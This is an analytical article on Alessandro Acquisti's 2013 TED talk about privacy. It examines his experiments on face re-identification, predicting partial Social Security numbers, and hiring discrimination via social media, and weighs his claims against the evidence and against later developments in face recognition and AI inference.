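# Alessandro Acquisti's TED talk "What Will a Future Without Secrets Look Like?" (2013)

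## The talk, its argument and its audience

*What will a future without secrets look like?* is a 15-minute talk on privacy that the economist Alessandro Acquisti gave at TEDGlobal in June 2013. TEDGlobal is a conference run by TED, an American organization that posts short talks online for free. Acquisti argued that software can link a stranger's face to sensitive facts about that person, that organizations can use such facts to steer people without their noticing, and that privacy notices do little to prevent this. Most of his evidence came from experiments he and his colleagues had run.

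Acquisti was then an associate professor of information technology and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. In his 2012 written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *What Facial Recognition Technology Means for Privacy and Civil Liberties*, he introduced himself as an economist by training and co-director of the university's Center for Behavioral Decision Research. Economists of privacy treat personal data as something people trade, and ask what a person gains and loses by handing it over and who profits. Behavioral economists in the field also run experiments, because people's choices about their data also depend on the wording or timing of a question, even when the stakes stay the same.

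The field's best-known puzzle is the privacy paradox, the gap between the value people say they place on privacy and what they do with their data. Acquisti encountered it before he studied it, while working at a startup that offered anonymous online payments during the dot-com boom. He told The Irish Times, for *Why technological privacy is an economic matter*, that the technology was good but nobody could work out who would pay for it. In *Nowhere to Hide*, a Carnegie Mellon University profile from the summer of 2013, he said that people do care about privacy, and that the way the choice is framed, or a belief that nobody should have to pay for a right, may explain part of the gap.

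### Dates and titles

Shortly before the conference, *TED Global newsmakers* (2013), a post on TED's blog, announced the talk for Friday 14 June in a session called "Tech Impact". The video went online on 17 October 2013 under the title "Why privacy matters". TED now lists only the month, but two other records agree on the day. In *Script to get direct download URLs for TED conferences*, the programmer andzi (2013) posted a copy of TED's catalogue on 25 December 2013, and its entry for the talk has the October date and the original title. *What will a future without secrets look like?* (2015), an entry in the television database TheTVDB dated 8 April 2015, has the same October date but the new title, so TED must have renamed the talk between the two records.

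Some copies of the same recording still circulate under the old title, *Why privacy matters*, including a Japanese translation. "Privacy is an illusion" is a different talk, which Acquisti gave at TEDxMidAtlantic, an independently organized event.

### The argument, step by step

Acquisti did not number his claims on stage. In the order in which he made them, they run as follows.

1. Any personal information can become sensitive information. Acquisti offered this as an observation that had grown clearer to him over the years, and he backed it with a trend. In 2000 people took about 100 billion photographs worldwide and put hardly any of them online. In 2010 Facebook's users uploaded 2.5 billion in a single month, most of them tied to a named person, and over the same decade computers became, by his figure, a thousand times better at recognizing people in photos. A snapshot that gave little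 away in 2000 could thus lead to its owner's name ten years later.

2. A face can lead to a name, and a name to facts that the person never disclosed. This takes three operations. Face recognition is software that scores how likely it is that two images show the same person's face. Re-identification means linking an unnamed record or photograph to a named person by matching it against another database. Inference means estimating a fact that a person never disclosed from facts that they did. Here Acquisti relied on experiments: his team found the Facebook photographs of about one in three student volunteers, and it predicted parts of Social Security numbers, the nine-digit numbers that US institutions use to identify people and often to verify who they are. He then moved to a forecast, in which strangers read such facts off their glasses or, one day, their contact lenses.

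3. More information does not make judgments fairer. Two experiments stand behind this claim. One concerned people's reactions to a job candidate's mildly embarrassing posts, and the other tested whether real US employers acted on what they found in applicants' profiles.

4. Organizations can influence people without their noticing. Acquisti began with a scene from the film *Minority Report*, set in 2054, in which advertisements address a shopper personally, and said that the film already underestimated what organizations could do. His own experiment, on advertisements that blend the faces of a person's friends, was "not yet completed". The claim therefore rested on earlier studies of blended faces and on a forecast.

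5. Notices alone do not protect people. Transparency, in this debate, means telling people how an organization will use their data, usually through a privacy notice. Acquisti called it necessary but not sufficient, and cited an experiment in which a 15-second delay cancelled the effect of a warning.

6. Alternatives exist. People can browse anonymously and send encrypted email, and researchers have found ways to mine data while preserving privacy. This is a statement about existing tools, with no experiment behind it. Acquisti suggested that people hear little about them because they would shift costs and revenues between those who hold data and those whom the data describe, and he hedged that explanation with a "perhaps".

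7. Control over personal information will therefore be "one of the defining fights of our times". This is a forecast joined to a call to action.

These claims need different amounts of evidence. One sound counterexample, which an experiment can supply, is enough to show that more data does not guarantee fair judgments or that a notice does not guarantee protection. The claim about "any personal information" is much broader. Photographs and birth dates make it plausible, but no list of examples could prove it. The claim about undetected influence was the weakest step in 2013. Without it, Acquisti had shown that strangers can learn things about a person and that employers may act on them, but not that anyone can tamper with the person's own choices, which is the subject of the last part of the talk.

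The Carnegie Mellon team built a phone app that displayed its guesses over a person's face, but only as a proof of concept, and never meant to release it. Whether companies or governments would do the same to millions of people depended on cost, law and custom as well as software. Before the conference, Acquisti told TED's blog, in *TED Global newsmakers*, that the obstacles to face recognition were "not systemic but transient", since the databases, software and computers all improved every year. He regarded real-time recognition on a mass scale as a matter of "when", barring some dramatic change.

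Acquisti did not oppose the technology itself. He opened the talk by granting that there is much to gain from analyzing personal data. In Carnegie Mellon University's profile, he described both welcome and alarming uses of face recognition. An agency could find missing children in databases of online photos, but an administration could also identify every participant in a peaceful protest.

Policymakers commonly pair transparency with control in a narrow sense, meaning settings or choices over who receives a person's data. In the talk, Acquisti called transparency "one of these mechanisms" but did not discuss this kind of control. He had done so two years earlier in *Privacy In The Digital Age* (2011), an essay for Canada's privacy commissioner. There he described experiments in which a feeling of control made people less careful. Participants with more say over the publication of their answers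 revealed more sensitive things, even when strangers were more likely to see and use them. The fight "for the control over personal information" therefore makes more sense as a fight over who has power over whom than as a fight for more privacy settings. A later presentation also suggests this reading. In it, Acquisti (2016) listed the idea that transparency and control can balance privacy with data analysis, and answered it with the line "Privacy is about protection from control".

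Acquisti had made much of the talk's argument in his 2011 essay, which moves from sensitive inferences drawn from public data, through the failure of control, to privacy-enhancing technologies (tools that let people use or exchange data while revealing less about individuals) as a reason for hope. He ended the essay by writing that technical ingenuity and self-regulation would not be enough without "direct policy intervention". At TEDGlobal he instead told his listeners that the tools were in their own hands, "just a few clicks away", and that noticing the manipulation was already half of the way to protecting themselves. This ending is more rousing, but it is hard to reconcile with an experiment in which people who had read a plain warning behaved 15 seconds later as if they had not.

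### The Garden of Eden and "Brave New World"

Acquisti began and ended with the story of Adam and Eve, and he read it in two ways.

The opening version is about shame. Adam and Eve realize that they are naked and "freak out", which Acquisti called a notorious privacy incident. He joked that today they would post about it and showed two invented tweets in which the couple banter about the apple and a missing pair of trousers. The joke shows how far the line between public and private has moved, and that line is central to his idea of privacy. In his lecture slides *The Economics of Privacy* (2010), he reviewed older definitions, such as the right to be left alone and a person's say over what others learn about them, and concluded that privacy is ultimately about negotiating between a private and a public sphere. He told the Atlanta Fed (2019) much the same, adding that as a student he had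 thought of privacy mainly in terms of data.

Shame doesn't support the rest of the argument well, though. If privacy only covers what is embarrassing, people with nothing to hide lose nothing without it, a conclusion Acquisti rejected in the middle of the talk. His closing version of the Adam and Eve story, which he traced to John Milton's *Paradise Lost*, leaves shame out. In the garden Adam and Eve are content and have everything material they need, but they don't know themselves. When they eat the fruit, they become aware and gain autonomy, the ability to direct their own lives, and must leave the garden as a result. Acquisti concluded that privacy is "both the means and the price to pay for freedom". He probably meant that people need some privacy to choose for themselves, and that they will have to give up some comfort to keep it.

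Acquisti was referring to the comfort of free online services. He said marketers present big data as a Garden of Eden for everyone, with free content and games. He predicted that within a few years, organizations would know people well enough to infer their desires before they had formed them, and might buy products for them before they knew they needed any. He thought Aldous Huxley's 1932 novel *Brave New World* depicted such a life better than George Orwell's work did. Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is about a state that watches people and frightens them into obedience. Huxley's citizens are comfortable but, in Acquisti's reading, coerced by technologies that people first built for freedom.

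In the novel, the way out comes from the Savage, a character who grew up outside this society and refuses its comforts. Acquisti paraphrased him as saying that people can regain their freedom, but only through great sacrifice. The actual exchange appears in a commentary that the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, published in the week the video came out. The Savage asks for poetry, danger and sin, and when one of the society's rulers tells him that he is claiming the right to be unhappy, he agrees. The sacrifice is greater than Acquisti suggested, since the Savage kills himself at the end of the book.

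Acquisti uses the stories of Eden and Huxley's world to answer people who might accept every result in the talk and still think the bargain is a good one, because the services are free and the recommendations are often right. He suggests that even if organizations used the data kindly and guessed correctly, people whose desires others anticipate and satisfy would have stopped choosing. This is a judgment about what makes a life go well, and he neither tests it with an experiment in the talk nor argues for it at length. He counts on his audience to find Huxley's world repellent, as most readers do.

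In the IAPP commentary, the author drew a milder lesson from the same passages, writing that consumers can happily choose not to be private so long as they understand the trade they are making. Acquisti would accept that people can choose this, but he doubts that they understand the trade. If a short distraction is enough to make people disregard what they have just read, informed consent is a weaker defense of the trade than the commentary's author supposes.

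He later used Genesis to make a different point, telling The Irish Times that the wish for privacy is not modern. He cited the fig leaves, along with evidence from ancient Greece and Rome, Java and the Tuareg.

### How many people have seen it

The talk had passed a million views by about December 2016, according to The Irish Times. A transcript page on a site that stopped updating in January 2020 lists 1,423,103 views. In April 2024 TED's own page listed 1,502,548, which was 39 more than a day earlier. At least two thirds of those views came in the first three years or so, and the talk had gained about 50 a day on average since 2020.

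A view count measures how many times a video was started, not how many different people watched it or how many of them reached the references to Milton and Huxley, which come after the twelfth minute. A classroom showing may add only one view. TED gives no breakdown by platform beside its figure, and the talk has also circulated elsewhere, including on YouTube, in a TED playlist called *The dark side of data* and in a radio hour, *The End of Privacy*, in which Acquisti was one of several speakers. Some totals also combine different recordings. His biography at The Conversation, for example, lists over a million views for his "TED talks", in the plural.

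Many viewers probably came to hear about facial recognition. TED's blog promoted the video with *The future of facial recognition* (2013), a list of seven facts about the technology, although Acquisti spent only about four of his fifteen minutes on the subject. He told The Irish Times that he felt the talk had helped to make policymakers and the public more aware of privacy, but that he had no direct research to show it.

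## From a photograph of a face to undisclosed facts

The face experiments in the talk combine identifying a person from their face with inferring other facts about them. A program can misidentify the face and attach someone else's facts to it, or identify the person correctly and infer something false about them. When a program chains the two steps, their success rates multiply. A program that names one person in three correctly, and then guesses a hidden fact correctly for one in four of those, gets everything right for one person in twelve. Acquisti acknowledged this briefly on stage, saying that "the accuracy keeps getting worse", while a slide showed the figure 27%.

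Acquisti had run the experiments with two colleagues at Carnegie Mellon: Ralph Gross, an expert on face recognition, and Fred Stutzman, who studied online social networks. They presented the results at Black Hat, a security conference, in August 2011, but did not publish the full design until 2014, the year after the talk.

### Putting a name to a face

In the first experiment in *Face Recognition and Privacy in the Age of Augmented Reality* (2014), Acquisti, Gross and Stutzman tried to name the members of a popular dating site, where people use pseudonyms to protect themselves. Without logging in to Facebook, they collected the main profile photos of about 275,000 users who seemed to live in one North American city. They then compared these faces with those in 5,818 dating profiles from the same city. PittPatt, a commercial program, scored more than 500 million pairs of faces in about 15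 hours.

The daters had hidden their names, so the team could not check matches against their real identities. It asked human coders, at least five per pair, to judge the best-scoring pair for each dating profile. Most coders saw a definite or likely match for 610 profiles (10.5%), the "1 in 10" that the researchers usually cite. When two thirds of the coders had to agree, the count fell to 369 (6.3%). The coders agreed only moderately with one another (0.40, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and both the software and the coders can mistake one person for a lookalike. On the other hand, the team used one Facebook photo per person and considered only the software's best match, and some daters were not on Facebook. A more persistent searcher would probably have found more of them. One in ten is a reasonable estimate of plausible matches, though no dater confirmed any.

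The second experiment, which Acquisti described in the talk, is more solid because the volunteers could check the result. On two weekdays, the team approached passers-by in the foyer of a campus building, and 93 of them sat at a laptop while its webcam took three pictures. As each volunteer filled in a survey, the software compared the pictures with faces in Facebook photos from the college's network, which had 27,371 members. Three graders later reviewed the ten best matches for each volunteer and all agreed on a match for 29 people (31%). The computation took 2.9 seconds on average. During the survey, the volunteers had also checked matches from a smaller set of photos, and 33% found a picture of themselves.

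The software produced a short list that somebody still had to look through. The conditions also made the task easier, since all but one of the volunteers had a Facebook profile, everyone faced the camera on request, and the search covered a single college. But about a tenth of the volunteers said they did not belong to the college's Facebook network, so even perfect software could have found no more than about 89% of them.

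Nearly half of the volunteers thought that strangers could not see their main profile photo, although Facebook had made all such photos public in 2009. One man told the researchers beforehand that his privacy settings would make him impossible to find, but the software found him in a photo that a friend had uploaded.

### Predicting Social Security numbers

The inference step came from Acquisti and Gross (2009), *Predicting Social Security numbers from public data*, which showed that an American's state and date of birth reveal a good deal about their Social Security number. The Social Security Administration had long issued numbers in a regular order within each state. After 1989, when a program for registering babies at birth began to spread nationwide, most newborns received their number soon after birth, so the numbers came to follow birth dates. Acquisti and Gross found the pattern in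 a public file of dead people's numbers and tested their predictions on more than half a million records from the same file, each time leaving out the record being predicted.

With a single guess, they got the first five digits right for 7% of the people born from 1973 to 1988 and 44% of those born from 1989 to 2003. Accuracy ranged from 2% for Californians born in 1980 to 90% for Vermonters born in 1995, because the sequence moves more slowly in a state with few births. All nine digits were much harder to guess. Even with up to 1,000 guesses per person, they succeeded for 0.8% of the older group and 8.5% of the younger one.

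They also tested the method on living people, using the birthdays and hometowns that 621 students had posted on a social network. With one guess per student, they got the first five digits right for 6.3%. Most of these students came from populous states and were born before the registration program, so this low figure fits the pattern in the death records. At TEDGlobal, Acquisti said only that the team "ended up predicting social security numbers", which viewers could easily take to mean complete numbers for most people.

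Discover's *Researchers Guess Social Security Numbers From Public Data* quoted Mark Lassiter, a spokesman for the Social Security Administration, who called the idea that Acquisti had cracked a code "a dramatic exaggeration". Lassiter added that the agency was already developing a system to assign numbers randomly, for reasons unrelated to the study. The agency introduced that system on June 25, 2011. Its *What is Social Security Number (SSN) Randomization?* lists as one benefit that numbers are harder to reconstruct from public information, the weakness that Acquisti and Gross had measured.

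People who already had a Social Security number kept it, however, and Acquisti and Gross had warned that randomization would do little for them. The method therefore doesn't work on children who have received their numbers since mid-2011, but older numbers still follow the pattern. In late 2026, most Americans over the age of 15 have one of these older numbers. The most predictable belong to people born after the registration program began, who are now in their late thirties or younger. The study also undercut legislators' common precaution of deleting the first five digits from public documents and leaving the last four, because the first five are easier to predict.

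### Where the 27% comes from

The third experiment combined the two methods. Seven months after the photo sessions, the team emailed the 29 volunteers whom it had identified and whose birth details it could find or estimate. Eighteen of them answered a new survey, hosted on a secure server so that the researchers could not see individual answers about Social Security numbers. The team correctly predicted the first five digits for three people within two attempts and for five people within four. Five out of 18 is 27.8%, which the slide showed as 27%.

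| Stage | People | Share of those photographed |
|---|---|---|
| Sat for a photograph | 93 | 100% |
| Identified from it | 29 | 31% |
| Answered the follow-up survey | 18 | 19% |
| First five digits right within four attempts | 5 | 5% |

The whole chain, from face to partial number, was shown to work for about 5% of the people who sat for a photograph. If the 11 who didn't reply were as predictable as those who did, the share would be about 9%. The slide's 27% applies only to people whom the team had already identified correctly and who then replied, which viewers had no way of knowing. In 2014 a writer for Communications of the ACM got the denominator wrong, reporting success for about 16% of "the identified students" when that figure covers only the 18 who replied and allows two attempts.

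Even a 5% success rate is far above chance. Acquisti and colleagues put the chance of guessing the first five digits at random within two attempts at 0.0028%, and their success rate of 16.7% is about 6,000 times higher. Four random attempts would double the chance to 0.0056%, about a thousandth of the 5% in the table. With only 18 respondents, though, the rate is very uncertain. A standard 95% confidence interval for five successes out of 18 runs from about 10% to 53%.

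The team also listed five interests for each respondent, and on average 3.7 of them were right. This is weaker evidence of inference, since the interests came from the person's own Facebook profile, and the researchers didn't report how accurate a list from another student's profile would have been. Before seeing any predictions, respondents rated how uncomfortable they would be with a stranger knowing their interests, averaging 5.1 out of 7, and with a stranger predicting their Social Security number, averaging 6.2.

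Acquisti calls facts obtained in this way "personally predictable information". US privacy rules often refer to "personally identifiable information", data that point to a particular person. His phrase emphasizes what somebody can work out once they know who the person is. The volunteers had posted photos of their faces, and many had also posted a birthday and a hometown. Their Social Security numbers, which they had never posted, could be inferred with some probability.

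The phone app ran the same chain on the spot, in less than three seconds according to Communications of the ACM. It saved time by treating the best-scoring face in its database as the right one and, if public records listed several people with the same name, picking one who lived in the state where the phone was. Acquisti and colleagues gave no accuracy figure for the app. Its screen showed a name and a number over the person's face, and nothing in the design they described would have told a user if both belonged to someone else.

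### "Transient, not systemic"

Acquisti said on stage that face recognition had improved by "three orders of magnitude", or a thousandfold, in a decade. The error rates his team cited fell from 0.54 for the best system in 1997 to 0.003 for the best in 2010, which is a 180-fold improvement over 13 years. Acquisti, Gross and Stutzman had called the same change "almost three orders of magnitudes" in *Faces of Facebook* (2012), their slides for a webcast, and they wrote "more than two" in the 2014 paper. The improvement was enormous by any of these descriptions, but the one in the talk is the least accurate.

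These error rates also make identifying someone in a large database look easier than it is. They measure the share of true matches the software misses when it is set to wrongly accept one in every 1,000 pairs of different people. At that setting, a search through the roughly 353,000 faces in the campus experiment would return about 350 false matches for each person, and a search through 280 million Americans would return about 280,000. Ranking the matches helps, but with the same software, a larger database brings in more faces that resemble the person being searched for.

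In his Senate testimony of July 2012, Acquisti had listed four reasons why the results did not yet scale up to the whole country. Comparing one face with 280 million others would take more than four hours on his team's hardware, there would be more lookalikes, poor light or an angled face would make recognition less accurate, and many people had no suitable photo online. He judged these limits "transient, not systemic", as he would again before the talk, because computing was getting cheaper, error rates were halving about every two years, researchers were working on difficult images, and social networks were amassing photos. He thought real-time recognition on a mass scale would probably be feasible "within a few years", for individuals as well as for companies and governments. In 2014, Gross told Communications of the ACM that identifying strangers on a street would be realistic "probably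 within the next five years".

Acquisti and colleagues were soon right about computing costs. In the 2014 paper, they cited a rented Amazon machine with more than 30 times the power of their original setup, enough to cut the 15-hour dating-site search to under half an hour.

The supply of photos looked like a harder obstacle to overcome, because the large collections belonged to a few companies. The legal scholar Woodrow Hartzog told Communications of the ACM that those companies were unlikely to share them, and that a startup would struggle to raise money for a product that broke their terms of use. But in January 2020 The New York Times reported that Clearview AI had copied more than three billion images from Facebook, YouTube and other sites, had attracted investors, and was selling face searches to police forces. PimEyes, a search engine for faces, sells a similar service to the general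 public. Acquisti's "few years" turned out to be seven or eight at most, and Gross's estimate was very close.

In 2024, two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, came closest to repeating the phone demonstration. They combined Meta's camera glasses with a language model, people-search sites and PimEyes, and filmed themselves learning the names and other personal details of strangers they met in public. The Carnegie Mellon team had to build its own database of faces, whereas the students could use a commercial one. Like the Carnegie Mellon team, the students did not release their software, and their published demonstration included no measured error rate.

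Lookalikes have proved the most persistent of the four obstacles. Better software makes false matches rarer, but the databases have grown from hundreds of thousands of faces to billions, and police often start from a poor image. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed, after face recognition software wrongly matched his driver's license photo to a blurry surveillance picture. Acquisti was right that the technology would become usable, but a usable system can still misidentify someone, and the consequences are worse when the people using it trust it.

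Company policy kept face recognition off smart glasses for longer than technical limits did. In December 2013 a startup announced NameTag, an app that was supposed to identify strangers through Google Glass, but Google had already said it would not approve face recognition apps for the device. Acquisti had told the Senate that companies held back mostly because they worried about how customers would react, and that they might wear down resistance by introducing the technology gradually. In February 2026 The New York Times reported that Meta was planning to add face recognition to its own glasses, under the internal name "Name Tag".

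### Can any information become sensitive?

The Social Security predictions depended on a quirk in the US numbering system, which the government has since removed for new numbers. The broader claim that any personal information can become sensitive needs support from inferences that work without such a quirk. *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law* (2026), by law professor Daniel Solove, cites an overview of 327 studies of such inferences, covering attributes such as health, religion, income and sexual orientation. It also reports that Facebook likes predicted race with 95% accuracy, political party with 85% and drug use with 65%.

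Those percentages come from a 2013 study by Michal Kosinski and colleagues. They measure how often a model, given one user from each of two groups, can tell which is which. A coin toss would score 50%, so 95% is very good and 65% is poor. *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) studied 2,623 Americans and found a correlation of up to 0.43 between predicted and actual income, which accounts for less than a fifth of the variation. A nosy neighbor would learn little from such a prediction, but an advertiser can profit from it, because being slightly better than chance across millions of people is worth money.

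Language models have mainly reduced the effort involved. The earlier researchers had to collect data and train a model for each attribute, whereas anyone can now give a general-purpose model some text and ask. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave GPT-4 the comments of several hundred Reddit users, and its first guess about attributes such as location, age and income was right about 85% of the time. Identifying people has also become easier. In early 2026 Simon Lermen and colleagues reported that language models could link up to 68% of the pseudonymous accounts in a test to the right match, with nine in ten of the proposed links correct. Older methods found almost none. People who write a lot online may now be identifiable from their writing alone, without the photograph that the dating-site experiment needed.

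Many privacy laws give extra protection to a separate class of sensitive data, such as health or religion, but Solove argues that inference defeats this approach. His main example is the retailer Target, which, according to a 2012 newspaper story, worked out which customers were pregnant from purchases such as unscented lotion and cotton balls. A list of sensitive data would include pregnancy but not purchases of cotton balls. He also argues that inference weakens consent, since the shoppers thought they were only telling the store what they had bought and had received no notice to the contrary.

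Solove concludes that privacy laws are "in a bind" whether they recognize inferences or not. If a law ignores them, companies can obtain protected facts from unprotected data. If it protects all data that could reveal a sensitive fact, hardly anything is left out. He had already written in *Personal and sensitive data*, a post for TeachPrivacy, that with modern analytics all personal data is likely to be sensitive. Acquisti's claim that it *can* become sensitive is weaker and easier to defend, because his own chain of inferences succeeded for about one person in twenty.

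A birthday that exposes part of a few people's Social Security numbers may not deserve the same treatment as a medical record. In *Data Is What Data Does*, Solove (2024) proposed that the law should be based on harm and risk instead of the type of data, which would allow for such distinctions. *AI privacy and the hidden architecture of harm from inference*, an essay in Tech Policy Press, takes a similar approach, calling for rules on the ability to draw inferences and for enforceable impact assessments. But both proposals require somebody to know what a given set of data could reveal, and Solove writes that people keep discovering new inferences that AI can make.

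## Biased judgments, hidden persuasion and steered privacy choices

In the middle of the talk, Acquisti moved quickly between three harmful uses of personal information, which makes them sound like a single danger. An employer who finds out an applicant's religion may turn the applicant down. An advertiser may persuade people in ways they cannot notice. A website may arrange its notices and questions so that visitors reveal more about themselves. The employer makes a decision about someone else, while the advertiser and the website change people's own decisions.

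### The hiring experiment

In *An Experiment in Hiring Discrimination via Online Social Networks* (2016), Acquisti and Christina Fong, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon, invented four job candidates: two Adams, one Christian and one Muslim, and two Mikes, one straight and one gay. They sent 4,183 applications for technical, managerial and analytic jobs in the US, one to each employer. The candidates had equivalent résumés, the same LinkedIn details and the same photo of a dark-haired white man. Only their Facebook profiles differed, and nothing in the application pointed to Facebook, so an employer could learn a candidate's religion or sexual orientation only by searching for his name.

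The researchers tested possible names on 496 people and kept those that did not affect guesses about a candidate's religion or sexual orientation. They also built the profiles from material in 15,065 real ones, so that no candidate seemed to share an unusual amount.

Facebook does not tell its members who has looked at their profile. Acquisti and Fong therefore estimated the number of searches from Google's statistics and LinkedIn's visitor counts, both of which miss some searches. They concluded that at least 10% of the employers, and probably 29%, had looked up a candidate.

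The two Mikes did equally well, with interview invitations from 10.6% of employers for the straight candidate and 10.7% for the gay one. The two Adams did not do equally well everywhere:

| Employers | Christian candidate | Muslim candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 12.6% | 11.0% |
| In Democratic counties | 12.1% | 12.4% |
| In Republican counties | 22.6% | 6.3% |
| Identified as having searched (59 employers) | 54.8% | 32.1% |

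Nationally, the Muslim candidate received 13% fewer invitations than the Christian one, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size. With roughly 1,045 employers per candidate, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 percentage point in his favor to about 4 points against him. The gap in Republican counties was statistically significant, and significantly larger than in Democratic ones. Acquisti and Fong found that employers in Republican counties both penalized the Muslim candidate and favored the Christian one, compared with the two Mikes.

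Most employers never saw the profiles, so the overall gap understates any effect on those who did. If 29% looked, a national gap of 1.7 points implies a gap of nearly 6 points among them. The same calculation casts doubt on the size of the 16-point gap in Republican counties, because it implies a gap of about 57 points among the employers who looked. Either employers there searched far more often than the national estimate, or chance exaggerated the gap. The direction of the gap is easier to believe because it also appeared in state-level data and in an online pilot, where people with hiring experience were biased against the Muslim candidate, especially if they were Republican and Christian.

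Acquisti and Fong assigned the profiles at random, but they could not assign employers to counties. They also could not identify the person who decided whether to call an applicant, so they used votes in the county of the company's headquarters as a proxy for that person's politics. Even with controls for firm, job and region, they found a correlation between county voting and bias, which does not establish that employers' politics caused the bias.

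Acquisti said in the talk that "discrimination was happening through social media for equally skilled candidates", and he did not mention regions. The applications went out from early 2013 through the summer, so he spoke before the experiment had ended. Acquisti and Fong published the final paper, *An Experiment in Hiring Discrimination via Online Social Networks*, in *Management Science* in March 2020. Its abstract reports no significant national difference for either pair of candidates and limits the conclusion to "some U.S. employers". This is narrower than his claim in the talk, but it still supports the point that more information need not make judgments fairer. US law restricts the use of religion in hiring, but employers could get around it by searching for a candidate's name.

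The experiment may also have missed some discrimination. It could not detect bias among employers who look candidates up online only after interviewing them, and its Muslim candidate was a US-born white man with an English-sounding name.

### Moral dissonance

In Acquisti's other experiment on bias, people judged a job candidate with slightly embarrassing posts. The harshest judges were those who had posted similar things themselves, a pattern he called moral dissonance. The idea is that people who have broken their own standards feel uncomfortable and can relieve the discomfort by condemning someone else.

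Acquisti did not name the study, but it closely matches one that Laura Brandimarte, his former doctoral student, presented at a workshop in Los Angeles that same month. Light Blue Touchpaper's blog post *Security and Human Behaviour 2013* (2013) summarizes her presentation. Brandimarte first recorded what about 400 online volunteers had disclosed about themselves. Four weeks later she asked them about a person who appeared in a drunken photo. Those who had since taken down drunken photos of their own judged the person most harshly. This fits the theory, but they may instead have learned that people lose jobs over such photos. A second study tested cause and effect by putting some participants in a "high-disclosure condition", and they too were less willing to hire someone who had disclosed.

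The study seems never to have become a published paper. Brandimarte's 2025 CV lists conference talks about it from 2013 and 2014, with titles such as "Baring Out with Iron Hands", but does not list it among her publications or working papers. An older CV lists a paper in preparation with Acquisti and Francesca Gino, "A Disclosure Paradox", which is probably the same work. The finding goes against the expectation that people will become more forgiving once everyone has something embarrassing online, but without a paper, outsiders cannot check how large the effect was or how the researchers measured it.

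### An advertisement with a friend's face

Acquisti described how a company could use a person's list of Facebook friends to tailor an advertisement to them. An algorithm would pick out the two friends the person likes most, and software would blend their faces into a new one for the advertisement's spokesperson. The person would see a stranger and like their looks without knowing why.

Acquisti said that earlier studies had found that people don't recognize even themselves in such blends, yet react to them positively. He did not name the studies. In a well-known one, published in 2008, Jeremy Bailenson and colleagues blended voters' faces into photos of political candidates, and hardly anyone noticed. Voters with weak or no party loyalties leaned toward the candidate who resembled them, while strong partisans did not.

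This makes the advertisement plausible, but researchers would still need to test whether people respond to a friend's face as they do to their own, and whether liking a face leads them to buy a product. They would also have to compare blends of friends' faces with blends of strangers' faces, because people tend to find averaged faces attractive regardless of whose faces are used.

Acquisti was running an experiment of this kind in 2013, but thirteen years later he appears to have published no results, so the talk's most memorable example of undetectable influence is still a hypothesis. His later work on advertising takes up other questions. EconPapers' *Details about Alessandro Acquisti*, a list of his economics papers last updated in January 2025, includes one on the effects of ad blocking and one on a system for studying online tracking and targeting. The lack of published results does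 not mean that the blended faces failed to persuade anyone, since researchers abandon experiments for many reasons, such as running out of money or losing a co-author. But they are also less likely to publish an experiment that finds no effect.

### Fifteen seconds

Acquisti had firmer evidence that organizations can steer people into disclosing more from *Sleights of Privacy* (Adjerid, Acquisti and colleagues, 2013), which appeared at a conference the month after the talk. Lawmakers and companies often respond to complaints about long privacy policies by promising shorter ones, so Idris Adjerid and his co-authors tested whether simple, readable privacy notices have a consistent effect on what people reveal.

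In one experiment, people's response to a privacy notice depended on how protective it seemed by comparison, even though the actual risk of disclosing stayed the same. The same policy may look protective or careless depending on whether someone has just seen a worse or a better one. A company that controls the comparison could therefore get users to disclose more without protecting them any better.

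The talk's 15-second result came from another experiment, in which students answered questions about their behavior on campus, including whether they had ever cheated in an exam. The researchers told one group that only other students would see the answers, and another group that faculty would see them too. When the questions followed immediately, the group that expected faculty to read the answers disclosed much less. When 15 seconds passed between the notice and the questions, both groups disclosed the same amount. Adjerid and colleagues call such a delay a misdirection, since it reduces the notice's effect without changing the risk.

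On stage, Acquisti gave neither the number of students nor the size of the effect. Both matter, since two groups can look alike when a delay has removed a difference or when the sample is too small to reveal one. A direct comparison of the notice's effect with and without the delay is stronger evidence. Acquisti, Adjerid and Brandimarte (2013) were more careful in their short summary, *Gone in 15 Seconds*, than Acquisti was in the talk. They wrote that transparency "might be easily muted" by framing or misdirection.

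In one respect, the experiment gave privacy notices a better chance of working than they have on real websites. The students read a plain statement about who would see their answers, then waited 15 seconds. Website users typically accept a long policy when they open an account, and may reveal something sensitive months later. On the other hand, a student who expected a professor to punish cheating might have remembered the warning longer than a student filling in a researcher's survey.

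Adjerid, Acquisti and Eyal Peer followed up the result on relative judgments in *Beyond the Privacy Paradox* (2018). They found that changes in the actual risk affected real choices less than hypothetical ones, while relative changes affected real choices more. This supports the earlier finding, though it comes from some of the same researchers. The original experiment remains the main evidence for the effect of the 15-second delay, and the exact number deserves less weight than the general point that attention fades quickly.

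Notices can also work. In *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026), Ignacio Cofone, a law professor at Oxford, reviews experiments in which people preferred websites with better privacy protection when a search engine displayed that information beside its results. In a study that Acquisti co-wrote, some paid more to buy from such sites. These findings are compatible with the 15-second result, because the shoppers saw the information at the moment they chose. Together, the results suggest that the timing of a notice matters at least as much as its wording.

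Giving people more control has a related problem. In the experiments Acquisti described in his 2011 essay, students who felt more in control revealed more. *Misplaced Confidences* (Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein, 2010) reports three online surveys at one university. Two lowered students' control over the publication of their answers, and the third raised it. None changed their control over who could read or use the answers afterwards. The paper's explanation is that publication is immediate, while misuse by a stranger is distant and uncertain, so people who control publication worry less about misuse, even if it has become more likely.

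The reverse happened in 2006, when Facebook introduced its News Feed. The feed displayed updates that users could already find by visiting their friends' profiles, yet users protested as if Facebook had exposed something new. Brandimarte and colleagues concede that the protest was partly rational, because information that takes effort to find is safer than information that is delivered automatically. Cofone also cites later work by James Mourey and Ari Waldman as finding that control lowers people's concern and makes them more willing to share. This is useful support from outside Acquisti's team, but it does not by itself show that people with more control end up worse off.

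### Are people simply choosing free services?

In 2013 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published a comment on a New York Times article about Acquisti. Its author praised him but objected to the newspaper's conclusion that people fail to act in their own best interest. The author found it "just as plausible" that people only say they want privacy, and serve their interests better by revealing information in return for free content, fuller interaction and more choice.

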